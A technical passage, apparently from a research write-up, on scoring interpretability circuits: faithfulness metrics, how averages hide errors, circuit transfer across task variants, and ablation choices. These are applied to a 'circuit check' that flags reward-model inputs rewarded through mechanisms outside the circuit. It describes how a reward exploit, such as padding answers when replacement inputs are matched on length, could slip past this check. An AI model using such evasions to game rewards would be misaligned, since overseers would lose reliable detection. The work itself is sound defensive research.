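When the output is a reward, a positive score means the reward was higher than the circuit can explain, and a negative score means the complement lowered it. Someone looking for undeserved rewards mainly needs to look for high positive scores. Taking the absolute value would treat r = −3 and r = 3 alike, which makes sense when the goal is to find any unusual mechanism. When the output is a loss, researchers reverse the subtraction so that a positive score still means the network did better than the circuit can explain.

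The score also depends on whether researchers take the absolute value before or after averaging over source inputs. For the normal answer in the example, the scrubbed output differs from the original by 0.5, 0 or 0.5, depending on the draw. The signed differences average zero, but the average absolute difference is 1/3 because it includes the random variation from the source inputs. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* defines a score of this general kind, which takes the absolute or squared difference between the model's score and the circuit's on each example before averaging, so that errors in opposite directions don't cancel.

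### Logit margin, loss or the whole output

When a language model picks an answer from a list, the margin is a natural output to measure. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit among the other candidates. A negative margin means the model is wrong. Often nobody knows the right answer to a new input, but researchers can use the intact model's answer instead and check whether the circuit also gives it the highest logit.

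The usual training loss of a language model depends on the same logits, but the same drop in margin can raise it by very different amounts. With two possible answers and a margin m, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)). If scrubbing lowers the margin from 10 to 5, the loss rises by less than 0.01, but if it lowers the margin from 1 to −4, the loss rises by about 3.7. The margin falls by 5 in both cases, but the model changes its answer only in the second. The margin is therefore better for measuring how much of the support for an answer came from outside the circuit, and the loss is better for finding out whether the answer depended on that support.

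The loss also does not depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong answers. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider this an advantage because they hope that explaining a low loss will take fewer paths than explaining the whole output.

KL divergence compares the model's probabilities for every possible answer with the circuit's, and does not require a right answer. But the hypothesis then has to explain every fluctuation in the output, including noise. This is partly why Redwood Research prefers to explain an expected loss. If every fluctuation had to be explained, researchers would have to explain the behaviour of a network with random weights, even though it does nothing interesting.

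A lower KL divergence does not always identify the better circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares pairs of circuits of the same size found by the same automated search method. The better circuit is usually the one that more often gives the intact model's answer under resampling ablation. The worse circuit had the lower KL divergence in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method. For the method with the highest rate, replacing activations with their averages raised that rate to 46.2%. When the question is why a particular reward is high, the reward is the most direct thing to measure.

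### Why dividing by a baseline is unstable

Many faithfulness scores divide by the full model's effect, which may be very small on a single input. Suppose the effect is the difference between two probabilities, and a circuit's difference is off by 0.02 on each of two prompts. If the full model's difference is 0.4 on one prompt and 0.001 on the other, the relative errors are 0.05 and 20, although the absolute error is the same.

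In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found this pattern in real circuits. In one experiment, GPT-2 small chose between singular and plural verbs. They measured how far its preference shifted when the subject changed from singular to plural, and divided the circuit's shift by the full model's. They called the distance of this ratio from 1 the unfaithfulness. Most prompts of one sentence type had low unfaithfulness, but one reached 20. Extreme values usually occurred where the full model's shift was close to zero, and the absolute gap between the circuit's shift and the model's tended to be smaller on those prompts. Wu and colleagues conclude that the extreme scores mostly come from the division and do not show that the circuit failed.

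For a whole dataset, they recommend adding up the effects before dividing, so that prompts with tiny effects have little influence. This makes the division stable, but it also lets opposite errors cancel. In the example above, if the circuit falls short by 0.02 on both prompts, the combined error is 0.04/0.401, or about 10%. If it falls short by 0.02 on one and overshoots by 0.02 on the other, the combined error is zero.

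A denominator can also be too large. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that if a network is usually confident and right, replacing its entire input produces a very large loss, so even a poor hypothesis seems to explain nearly everything. Suppose the loss is 0.1 in the intact network, 1.1 after scrubbing, and 10 after replacing the entire input. The hypothesis then scores 1 − 1.0/9.9, or about 90%, even though the probability of the right answer has fallen from about 90% to 33%. They suggest using the loss from giving every answer the same probability as the baseline instead. With two possible answers, that loss is about 0.69, and the hypothesis would score about −69%.

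Measuring the unexplained output in its original units avoids both problems. However, Wu and colleagues also found that this absolute gap tends to grow with the size of the model's effect, so an input with an unusually high reward might have a larger gap for harmless reasons. If there are enough trusted inputs, researchers could compare that input with trusted ones that received a similar reward.

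### How averages hide errors

A wrong hypothesis can get a perfect average score, as a network with only four possible inputs shows. Each input is a pair of bits, and the right answer is their XOR, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. The network instead always returns the first bit. The hypothesis is that the network returns the second bit, so researchers may replace the first bit at random.

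| Input | Right answer | Network's output | Average scrubbed output | Original error | Average scrubbed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The hypothesis is completely wrong, and the average scrubbed output differs from the network's output by 0.5 on every input. Yet measured by average error, the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss, because the average error is 0.5 both before and after scrubbing. Scrubbing increases the error on two inputs and decreases it on the other two, and these changes cancel in the average. The usual formula for loss recovered gives 0/0 here, because shuffling the right answers also produces an average error of 0.5.

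The same thing can happen when a network performs better than chance. Suppose a network should add up a list of numbers, the last of which is −1 or 1 with equal odds, but its answer is always 2 too high. The hypothesis is that the last number is irrelevant. If the true last number is 1, replacing it at random gives an error of 0 or 2, which averages 1. If it is −1, the error is 2 or 4, which averages 3. The average error across all inputs is still 2, so the wrong hypothesis again recovers 100% of the loss. Looking at each input separately reveals the change. This cancellation can happen only if scrubbing reduces the error on some inputs, so it is more likely when the original network performs badly.

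Comparing ranks would not expose the mistake in the XOR case, because the unexplained output has the same size on all four inputs. Researchers also have to look at how large the scores are. Here each score is 0.5, which is half the distance between the two possible outputs.

Averaging can still be useful. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider prompts about which of two animals is bigger. Some parts of a model store facts about animals, while others make common words more likely. If the dataset also contains the same prompts with "smaller" in place of "bigger", the boost to common words helps on one version and hurts on the other. It cancels in the average, so researchers can study the animal facts without also explaining this boost. On a single prompt, the boost doesn't cancel and becomes part of the unexplained output. Calibration can allow for this if the boost is about as strong on the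 trusted inputs.

A real circuit can have a high average score even if it fails on rare inputs. Zhang and colleagues measured how often circuits give the same answer as the full model, separately for prompts the model gets right and wrong. When they replaced the complement's activations with averages, the circuit from *Interpretability in the Wild* had an average faithfulness of 0.956. It gave the model's answer on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. This may be partly because many of the model's errors have small margins, so a slight difference between circuit and model can change the answer. But every circuit they tested on this task still showed a gap when they compared right and wrong answers with similar margins.

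Zhang and colleagues then searched for the missing computations. They added 63 pairs of an attention head and a sentence position to the circuit. This raised the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points. They measured this on 26,000 new prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong. A circuit could disagree with the model on all 225 and still match it on more than 99% of the prompts.

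Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found another possible rare mechanism in the same task. The circuit's output often differed most from the model's when the sentence mentioned a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. They suggest that components outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but active in romantic ones. Such components would have little effect on an average over ordinary sentences, but the unexplained output on a single sentence about a necklace could reveal them.

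### Why one input can agree by accident

A single-input score can also be misleadingly good. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, a circuit with only 31 connections had an unfaithfulness of 0.267 on one prompt. As they allowed more connections, unfaithfulness rose as high as about 80, even though a larger circuit contains more of the network and would be expected to resemble it more closely.

Their explanation is that a circuit and a network can compute very different functions that happen to have the same value at one point. Suppose the output is the sum of three components, which contribute 3, 2 and −2 on a particular input. A circuit with only the first component gives 3, which is exactly right. Adding the second gives 5, which is wrong, and adding the third brings the total back to 3. The one-component circuit was right only because the components it left out cancelled on this input. On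 another input, where they contribute 2 and −1, it would be off by 1. (For simplicity, the replacement activations here contribute zero on average.)

To avoid rewarding such coincidences, Wu and colleagues define a pessimistic unfaithfulness. If U(m) is the unfaithfulness of the circuit that a search method finds when it aims for m connections, the pessimistic version is the highest unfaithfulness at that size or any larger size:

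Ū(m) = max U(k), for all k from m up to the number of connections in the whole network

In practice, they take the maximum over the sizes they tested. A small circuit then gets a good score only if the larger circuits also agree with the network. In the three-component example, the absolute error of the one-component circuit rises from 0 to 2. On the verb prompt, the pessimistic unfaithfulness at 31 connections is about 80 instead of 0.267.

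The score of 80 also makes the disagreement look much larger than it was, because the denominator is small. Wu and colleagues measured preference as a difference between two probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1, and the circuit and the full model can differ by at most 2. For the ratio to reach 80, the full model's effect on this prompt must have been no more than about 0.025.

The circuit check could use the pessimistic idea without the division. Researchers would choose several circuits of increasing size before seeing the new input, calculate the unexplained output for each, and keep the largest absolute value. They would have to do the same for every trusted input, because the maximum of several scores is usually higher than a single score. An exploit that matched the smallest circuit's prediction by chance would then also have to match the larger circuits' predictions.

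## Does a circuit found on some inputs still describe the model on others?

A high unexplained output is suspicious only if the circuit would have reproduced the model's output on an ordinary input of the same kind. Circuits often fail to do this, even in tests with no attacker and no planted behaviour. They lose accuracy when researchers reword the task, ask about a different item in a list, or select prompts that the model gets wrong. Some of these failures occur because the model uses a different mechanism, but others occur only because the circuit was poor or because the model scored the right answer and an alternative almost equally.

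In 2024, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found that some of the prompts on which a circuit disagreed most with the full model were ordinary. In one Python function description, the next parameter should be "names". The full model ranks "names" first, but the circuit ranks "image" first, which is a parameter from the source input. A detector that flagged every such disagreement would flag this prompt, although nothing unusual happened in the model.

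*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested the name-choosing circuit from *Interpretability in the Wild* on versions of the sentence about John and Mary that also repeat Mary's name. The circuit did better than the full model. Some of its attention heads detect repeated names, and in the circuit only John's second mention has a path to them, so repeating Mary's name can interfere in the full model but not in the circuit. Restoring the paths from Mary's extra mentions brought the circuit closest to the model's behaviour. This took 10 connections when her name occurred twice and 20 when it occurred three times. The model still used every component of the original circuit, but the circuit lacked connections that had made no difference on the original sentences.

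Studies from 2026 agree that circuits can fail on ordinary inputs, but they disagree about how often a different mechanism is the reason.

### Variants of the same task

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 versions of four tasks: choosing the right name, recalling which object is in which box, adding numbers, and continuing a repeated sequence. Versions of the same task differ in complexity, wording or labels (such as "Person X" instead of "John"). They used GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, although only Llama did well enough on all four tasks for them all to be included. For each version, they found a circuit on 600 prompts and tested it on 200 others. Each circuit kept 5% of the model's connections. The other connections received activations from an altered prompt, such as one that asks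 about a box nobody has mentioned.

If C_i is the circuit found on version i, D_j is the set of test prompts for version j, and F is faithfulness, the shortfall when the circuit moves from i to j is

Δ(i→j) = F(C_j, D_j) − F(C_i, D_j)

Both terms use the same prompts, so a version on which every circuit does badly doesn't produce a shortfall by itself. To estimate the noise, Rai and colleagues drew two random resamples of a version's test prompts, scored the same circuit on both, and repeated this 2,000 times. The noise level is the 95th percentile of the difference between the two scores, and its median across versions was 5.6 percentage points. A transfer counts as a failure only if the shortfall exceeds the noise level of both versions.

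| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the name | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions, and some one-way failures were large. In one set of prompts, Qwen reads a list of eight objects in eight boxes and has to name the object in one of them. On questions about the last box, the circuit found on those questions scored 0.93, while the circuit found on questions about the first box scored 0.27. On questions about the first box, the last-box circuit scored no lower than the first-box circuit. Difficulty is unlikely to explain the failure, because Qwen answered between 96% and 99% of questions correctly at the three list positions for which Rai and colleagues give its accuracy.

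When a circuit fails in only one direction, one mechanism may contain the other, or two distinct mechanisms may overlap. Rai and colleagues therefore treat only the seven pairs that failed in both directions as strong evidence of different mechanisms. Three of the seven are the change from names to letters, one in each of the three models. Llama got every prompt right in both versions, but each version's circuit fell short on the other, by 14 points in one direction and 10 in the other.

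Even these circuits shared many connections. Their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them, ranged from 0.30 to 0.48 across the seven pairs. Two circuits found on separate halves of the same version had a similarity of 0.58, and two random circuits of this size would have 0.026.

These comparisons depend on the quality of the circuits. The main search method, EAP-IG, uses gradients to estimate how much the output would change if researchers patched each connection, and averages the gradients over several steps between the altered and the clean input. When its circuits were tested on the prompt version they were found on, all 69 scores were above 0.3, with a median of 0.90. EAP, which skips the averaging, did much worse. Of its 59 scores on the same test, 17 were below 0.3, including four that were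 zero or negative, which means those circuits did no better than ablating the whole model. The lowest score was −0.85, for GPT-2 on sentences about three people. Rai and colleagues warn that a change in score between versions isn't evidence about mechanisms when the circuit doesn't explain the data it was found on.

Comparing against a weak circuit can also hide a failure to transfer. On sentences with an added distraction, the GPT-2 circuit found on those sentences scored 0.56, while one found on plain sentences that mention the giver first scored 0.89. The shortfall is negative, so the transfer counts as a success, but mainly because the search did badly on the sentences with a distraction.

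### Trusted inputs with several mechanisms

The trusted inputs may involve more than one mechanism. Rai and colleagues tested this by mixing two tasks. In Llama, the addition circuit had a faithfulness score of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the box task, while the box circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. A single circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. Of its connections, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit, and 2% in neither. High faithfulness on the trusted inputs is therefore no evidence that they share one mechanism.

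If developers search for the circuit using more kinds of ordinary input, fewer ordinary inputs should later set off an alarm in the circuit check, but this doesn't always work. With EAP, the circuit from the same mixture scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on the box task. Search methods usually average each connection's importance over all the prompts, so they may also recover only part of a mechanism that few prompts use.

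Rai and colleagues suggest first grouping the prompts by which connections matter on each, then finding a circuit for each group. In all seven pairs that had failed both ways, the grouping largely separated the two versions. In four of the seven, the resulting circuits clearly covered different versions, compared with two when the prompts were split at random. For the other pairs, the grouping was not consistently better than a random split. A circuit check would also need a rule for assigning a new input to a group, which Rai and colleagues leave for future work.

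### Different circuits for the same computation

A circuit can change a great deal while the model's computation stays the same. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten more, and then the first five again. The model should continue with the sixth word. The words came from one of four bands, from rare to common in the models' training data, or from a mix of the bands in proportion to word frequency. Using three fresh sets of prompts for each of these five conditions in each model gave 75 circuits.

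Bayat Makou and colleagues found the circuits with ACDC, a method that goes through the connections and removes each one whose ablation changes the model's output probabilities by less than a chosen threshold. They used resampling ablation, with activations from prompts in which random words replace the five repeated words. The circuits kept 30.9% of the connections in the smallest model and 2.8% in the largest.

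Circuits from the same band differed almost as much as circuits from different bands. In the largest model, the average Jaccard similarity was 0.385 between circuits from the same band and 0.366 between circuits from different bands. Across all five models, the gap ranged from 0.013 to 0.032. This gap was statistically reliable, but most of the variation between circuits came from repeating the search on fresh prompts. Of the connections that appeared in only one band's circuits, just 1–2% appeared in all three searches.

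If those connections carried out a computation that only rare words need, adding them should help mainly with rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues added each band's own connections to the core that all the circuits shared and measured the gain in accuracy. The average gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the band the connections came from. In every model above 70 million parameters, a somewhat larger core, which most bands shared, recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Activations from one band could also replace those from another without disrupting the computation.

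A test that finds no difference may be too weak to detect one. To check for this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small networks on a task with two rules, in which one cue means "copy from the prompt" and another means "ignore the prompt and answer from memory". In six networks, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and their tests detected the difference. On the copying task, the tests would probably have missed advantages smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points. They also could not detect differences between positions in the text, or between features inside a single component.

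A result from Bayat Makou and colleagues complicates the many one-way failures that Rai and colleagues found. In the largest Pythia model, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands reached only 71.7% on rare words. The full model was at least 92.9% accurate on every band. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to size, because the circuits for rare words were larger and contained most of the connections in the others. So accuracy can drop by about 20 points without any sign of a second mechanism. In a smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement, the circuits for rare words were not systematically larger, and transfer was better from common to rare words than the reverse in four of the five models.

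The two studies are compatible because Rai and colleagues changed the form of the prompts, while Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only how common the words were. Their results also depend heavily on the search method. EAP-IG worked well for Rai and colleagues, but in the larger Pythia models it recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy at sizes where ACDC recovered 79–99%. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that EAP-IG ranks each connection separately, so the top-ranked ones may not form a working circuit.

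### Testing connections or whole components

ACDC selects individual connections, but researchers often test the resulting circuits more loosely. In an edge-level evaluation, only the selected connections carry information about the input under study. A source-level evaluation keeps all of a component's outgoing connections if the circuit includes at least one of them. For example, if a component feeds 100 later components and the circuit includes one of those connections, a source-level evaluation keeps all 100.

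This raised the apparent accuracy of circuits by up to 85 percentage points in Bayat Makou and colleagues' experiments. It would also make a circuit check less sensitive, so the check would raise fewer false alarms but could miss an exploit whose influence travelled from a component in the circuit along a connection that the hypothesis had left out.

Miller and colleagues seem to have found the opposite for the name-choosing circuit in GPT-2. The original evaluation replaced whole components with averages, and the circuit recovered 87% of the logit difference. When Miller and colleagues replaced connections instead, the scores rose. When they also limited the replacements to the text positions that the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%. A score above 100% is also a mismatch, because it means the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the model does. They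 recommend testing a circuit at the level at which its designers specified it, so a claim about connections should be tested by replacing connections.

Even with a fixed method, scores vary widely from prompt to prompt. Miller and colleagues found that the middle half of the scores could span as much as 50 percentage points, and a few extreme scores reached tens of thousands of percent. Scores were also consistently higher when the sentence mentioned the giver before the recipient. Calibration on trusted inputs has to cover this spread, and it would mislead if the trusted inputs had one word order and the new input had the other.

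### Prompts that the model gets wrong

A model's own mistakes are a useful test because they occur without an attacker, though they are rare on some tasks. The original name-choosing circuit reproduces GPT-2's right answers far more often than its wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in circuits from three automated methods. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which each circuit gave the same name as the full model.

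| Circuit | Size | Mean ablation: model right | Mean ablation: model wrong | Resampling: model right | Resampling: model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, found by hand | 26 heads | 99.5 | 15.2 | 91.2 | 40.6 |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 97.3 | 11.8 | 91.5 | 24.8 |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 99.1 | 41.7 | 97.8 | 51.4 |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 connections | 98.3 | 11.4 | 93.7 | 17.6 |

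Edge Pruning uses gradient descent to learn which connections to keep. The objective for all three automated methods was to match the model's full output probabilities, including on prompts the model got wrong, so the gap isn't simply the result of rewarding right answers. The EAP-IG circuit kept about a fifth of the model's connections and still missed about half of the model's errors.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many false alarms a detector would raise if it flagged every prompt on which the original circuit and the full model chose different names. Zhang and colleagues' test pool had 100,000 prompts, of which GPT-2 got 884 wrong. With resampling ablation, the detector would flag about 9,200 prompts, nearly all of which the model answered correctly. With mean ablation, it would flag about 1,250, including about 750 that the model got wrong. All of these would be false alarms,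 because none of the prompts contains a planted anomaly. A threshold set on trusted inputs could reduce the number of alarms, but the model's ordinary mistakes would still be among the highest-scoring inputs, alongside any real anomalies.

This pattern does not always hold. On Python function descriptions, an EAP-IG circuit with 500 connections in a four-layer model reproduced 69.4% of the model's wrong answers and 65.6% of its right ones under mean ablation. For the circuit researchers found by hand, switching to resampling narrowed the gap between right and wrong answers from 41.3 to 8.2 percentage points, mainly because agreement on right answers fell from 77.1% to 47.2%. A small gap can therefore mean that a circuit reproduces both right and wrong answers poorly.

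The rarity of errors does not fully explain the gap either. Gemma-2 2B got 38.4% of a set of difficult science questions wrong, so the search had many errors to work with. A circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced 80.3% of the model's right answers but only 54.4% of its wrong ones. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-2's errors half the total weight in the search. The circuit's agreement with GPT-2 rose from 9.3% to 37.0% on errors and fell from 98.7% to 91.0% on right answers.

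Some errors may occur because the model's margin between answers is small, so Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a right answer that had a similar margin. On the difficult science questions, a circuit with 2% of Llama's connections agreed with 80.0% of all right answers, 54.9% of errors and 46.7% of the matched right answers, so difficulty could account for the whole gap between right answers and errors. For the original name-choosing circuit under resampling, matching reduced the gap from 50.5 to 31.3 points, so difficulty explained only part of it.

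To find out what explained the rest, Zhang and colleagues studied 137 errors that the original circuit reproduced only after they restored some of the missing attention heads. For example, when completing a sentence in which Courtney gives a bone to Sara, the model names Courtney as the recipient. Some heads in the circuit normally suppress the giver's name. The restored heads carry information from the object word, here "bone", that changes this suppression. Inserting only the changed suppression signal into the original circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 errors. Replacing the object information with that from a sentence containing "snack" corrected 107 of the answers.

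The object's influence fits the earlier finding by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso that this circuit did especially badly on sentences about romantic objects. It doesn't show that romance is the cause, since Zhang and colleagues could not identify which property of the object matters. In both cases, a circuit check would correctly detect that something outside the circuit affected the output, but it would be wrong to conclude that this had never happened on ordinary inputs.

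### How to tell the causes of a drop apart

If a circuit fails on a new input, researchers should first test it on trusted inputs that were not used to find it. If it does badly on those too, as many EAP circuits do, they can learn little about the new input from the failure. They can then repeat the search on several fresh sets of trusted inputs and keep the connections that most searches select. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' experiments, this raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. If the improved circuit succeeds on the new input, the original was probably missing something that the model also uses on trusted inputs.

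Adding components nearly always helps a little, so this test needs its own control. The name-choosing circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors with the heads that Zhang and colleagues restored, but only 17.3% to 41.3% with random additions of the same structure. Shifting the circuit's output towards the giver's name, with the same loss of right answers, reproduced 20.4%. The improvement therefore depended on which heads were restored, and was more than a general shift towards the giver's name.

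Researchers can check whether the input is merely hard by comparing it with trusted inputs on which the full model had a similar margin. Under resampling, the original name-choosing circuit changed 28.7% of the right answers with margins as small as those of the model's errors, compared with 8.8% of all right answers. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence of a new mechanism when the margin is small, and the size of the drop in margin is more informative.

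The case for a change of mechanism is much stronger if the original circuit works well on trusted inputs, a circuit found on the new kind of input works well there, and each fails on the other's inputs by a margin larger than the noise. It is not enough for only one circuit to fail on the other's inputs, because the two may differ only in size. Researchers can then patch the suspected components to see whether those components produce the unexpected output, as Zhang and colleagues did with the suppression signal. They should also run the same tests on a network known to have two mechanisms, to check that the tests can detect a difference.

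Most of these comparisons need many inputs, but the circuit check starts with one. Researchers could write variants of the new input, find a circuit on some of them and test it on the rest. The variants would have to keep whatever caused the drop. If an exploit depends on one exact string, rewording the input could remove the mechanism they are looking for. To guard against this, they can score the original circuit on each variant and use only the variants on which the drop persists.

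## Which inputs should supply the replacement activations when the new input is unusual?

Source inputs must meet two requirements that conflict when the new input is unusual. They must not trigger the unintended mechanism, which is a reason to use trusted inputs, and they must resemble the new input closely enough for the network to combine activations from both. Suppose the trusted inputs are short questions about cooking and the new input is a long legal contract. If the replacements come from the cooking questions, the patched network processes a mixture of activations that never occurs in normal use, and its output may change for that reason alone. If they come from unvetted contracts, these may trigger the same unintended mechanism, and patching would then reintroduce it.

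*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two effects of replacing an activation. Deletion removes the information the activation carried about the input. Spoofing inserts false information, so that later components either treat the input as a different one or receive contradictory signals and behave in ways they never did in training. The circuit check needs to measure deletion, but the unexplained output includes both effects.

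### A long answer among short ones

Suppose a network rewards a coding assistant's answers according to the formula

output = 3s + r − |a − b|

As in the earlier example, s is 1 if the assistant completed the task and 0 if it did not, and r is a bonus unrelated to the task. The components a and b each measure the length of the answer in hundreds of lines. They are always equal in a normal run, so the last term is zero. The circuit contains s and a, and the complement contains r and b. On the trusted inputs, r is 0, and half the answers have 100 lines and half have 200.

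An honest answer of 900 lines earns a reward of 3. When trusted inputs supply the replacements, a stays at 9 but b becomes 1 or 2. This lowers the average output from 3 to −4.5, leaving 7.5 unexplained. The honest answer therefore looks very suspicious, because every trusted input has an unexplained output of only 0.5, as a and b never differ by more than 1 there. Strictly speaking, the circuit is incomplete, since the output depends on whether a and b agree, but researchers would have little reason to notice this from the trusted inputs.

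Now suppose a 900-line exploit does not complete the task but contains a string that sets r to 3. It also earns a reward of 3. If the source inputs are other long answers with the same string, r stays at 3 after the replacement and the unexplained output is zero. If only half of them contain the string, the unexplained output is 1.5.

### Random and matched trusted inputs

Taking the replacement activations from random trusted inputs tests the broadest claim, that the output on the new input would be the same whichever trusted input supplied the activations outside the circuit. When the new input is unusual, this claim can fail just because the input differs from the trusted ones in length, language or format, so the typical error is a false alarm.

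The source input and the new input may also differ in length. A language model computes separate activations for each token (a word or part of a word), so a source input of 200 tokens supplies no activations for token 700 of a longer new input. Researchers need a rule for which positions correspond. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compares prompts of different lengths and defines the patching locations by their position in the model's response. Another rule might give a different score, so researchers should choose the rule before they see the new input.

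Researchers can take the replacements only from matched trusted inputs, which share the new input's nuisance features. These are properties that researchers accept as harmless and list in advance. Calibration has to use the same matching. The claim under test is then the narrower one that nothing in the complement matters apart from the nuisance features. In the example, taking replacements from trusted answers of 900 lines would give the honest answer a score of 0 and the exploit a score of 3.

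Matching the replacement inputs to the new input on a nuisance feature, such as length, hides any exploit that works through that feature. If the network gave a bonus to any answer of more than 800 lines, an assistant could get the bonus by padding its answer. Replacement inputs of the same length would get the same bonus, so the score would stay at zero.

Matching inputs also quickly become scarce as the number of features to match grows. If each nuisance value occurs independently in 10% of trusted inputs, the expected number of matches among 10,000 trusted inputs is about ten for three features and 0.1 for five.

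### When nothing matches

Causal scrubbing has a stricter form of this problem, because it can build tests only from the data it is given. Redwood Research gives the example of a text in which the same first name appears at tokens 12, 45 and 317, and the same last name at tokens 13, 46 and 234. There is probably only one such text on the web. If a hypothesis allows a component's activation to be replaced only with one from a text that shares this property, no other text can supply the replacement.

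When researchers explain average behaviour, the input under study belongs to the dataset, so it always matches itself. If no other input matches, the procedure can only replace the activation with itself, and the hypothesis passes at that component without being tested. In the circuit check, the new input is not in the trusted set, so it may have no matches. Researchers should record such a case as untested. If they added the new input to the trusted set, the procedure would again replace the activation with itself, and an exploit would pass at that component too.

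Researchers can construct matching inputs instead of searching for them, as Redwood Research suggests, or they can accept approximate matches. Causal scrubbing requires exact equality, so if a component encodes the number of lines, an activation from a 905-line answer cannot replace one from a 900-line answer. Redwood Research has experimented with a generalised version in which the hypothesis assigns different probabilities to different swaps. This version could favour close matches, but conceptual problems remain, including how to combine two hypotheses.

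### Edited and generated inputs

A minimally edited source input is a copy of the new input with one relevant detail changed. For example, when the task is to complete a range of years, researchers change the first year to end in "01", which makes every two-digit completion equally valid. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) uses pairs of questions about the same image, such as "Should I stop?" and "Should I go?", and checks for each model whether the changed word is a single token. Changing only one token keeps the positions aligned and most activations compatible.

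Using an edited copy of the input tests whether the complement's response to the edited detail affects the output, which is useful once researchers suspect a particular detail. Removing the string from the 900-line exploit gives a score of 3, while changing an unrelated phrase gives 0 because the string is still there. Li and Janson call this a partial ablation, since the replacement activations still depend on the original input and may contain information about it. A low score therefore rules out only the detail that researchers changed. Deciding what to change for each task also takes human ingenuity, and some tasks may have no suitable edit.

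Generated inputs can fill gaps in the trusted set. Researchers could ask a language model for 900-line answers on the same topic and in the same format, and check that these contain nothing suspicious. They would then test the claim that the complement contributes nothing beyond the properties specified for the generator. The test may raise a false alarm if the generated answers lack some harmless property of the new input. It may also miss the exploit if the generator reproduces it, which is a particular risk when the generator and the assistant had similar training.

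Researchers have to choose which relationships between activations a replacement should preserve and which it should break. A replacement that is consistent with the rest of the network would delete almost nothing, because the activations nearly determine each other. Li and Janson note that a neuron's value can usually be recovered almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer, so a replacement consistent with all of them would be nearly the original activation. Some researchers who study which parts of an image matter use a similar kind of replacement, changing a pixel to a value that is likely given the pixels around it.

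### Averages and learned constants

Researchers can also do without source inputs in each run and give every component in the complement a fixed value, such as the average used in mean ablation. Optimal ablation, the method that Li and Janson introduced, uses the constant that does the least damage to the model's outputs on the task:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

M(X) is the model's normal output on a random input X from the task, and M(X, a) is its output with the component fixed at a. L measures the difference between the two outputs. Researchers usually start with a at the average activation and adjust it by gradient descent.

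No replacement that is independent of the input can have a lower expected loss than a*. A random replacement is drawn from a set of fixed values, each with an expected loss at least as high as that of a*, so the average over them is at least as high too. Because a* also carries no information about the particular input, Li and Janson attribute any extra loss under resampling to spoofing.

The additional loss was large when they ablated single attention heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 small on the task of choosing the right name. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 17.7% of that under resampling, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 11.1% of that under zero ablation. They also searched for the best circuits under each method. For circuits with 1,000 connections, the loss under optimal ablation was 88% lower than under resampling and 32% lower than with edited prompts,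 so even carefully edited prompts seem to cause some spoofing.

The choice of method also changes how good a known circuit looks. Under the other ablation methods, Li and Janson found circuits with fewer connections and 84–85% less loss than the one researchers had found by hand for this task. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss. Bayat Makou and colleagues also point out that the choice of ablation can change which circuit a search recovers. Researchers who change the source of the replacements should therefore repeat the search, or at least recalculate the trusted scores.

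Optimal ablation tests whether the circuit can perform the task when the components outside it are fixed at some constant values. This is a weaker claim than the one resampling tests, and Li and Janson acknowledge that the constants may activate mechanisms the model did not previously use for the task. They consider this unlikely on complex tasks because a model would waste capacity by keeping many unused alternatives.

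The constant is also a problem for unusual inputs because it is a compromise between the inputs on which researchers learned it. In the example, 1.5 is one of the best constants for b on the trusted inputs, but the honest 900-line answer still scores 7.5. Researchers can't learn the constant on the new input itself either. For the exploit, the search would set r back to 3 and b to 9, and the unexplained output would disappear.

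The table gives the unexplained output for each choice.

| Replacement activations | Honest answer, 900 lines | Exploit, 900 lines |
|---|---|---|
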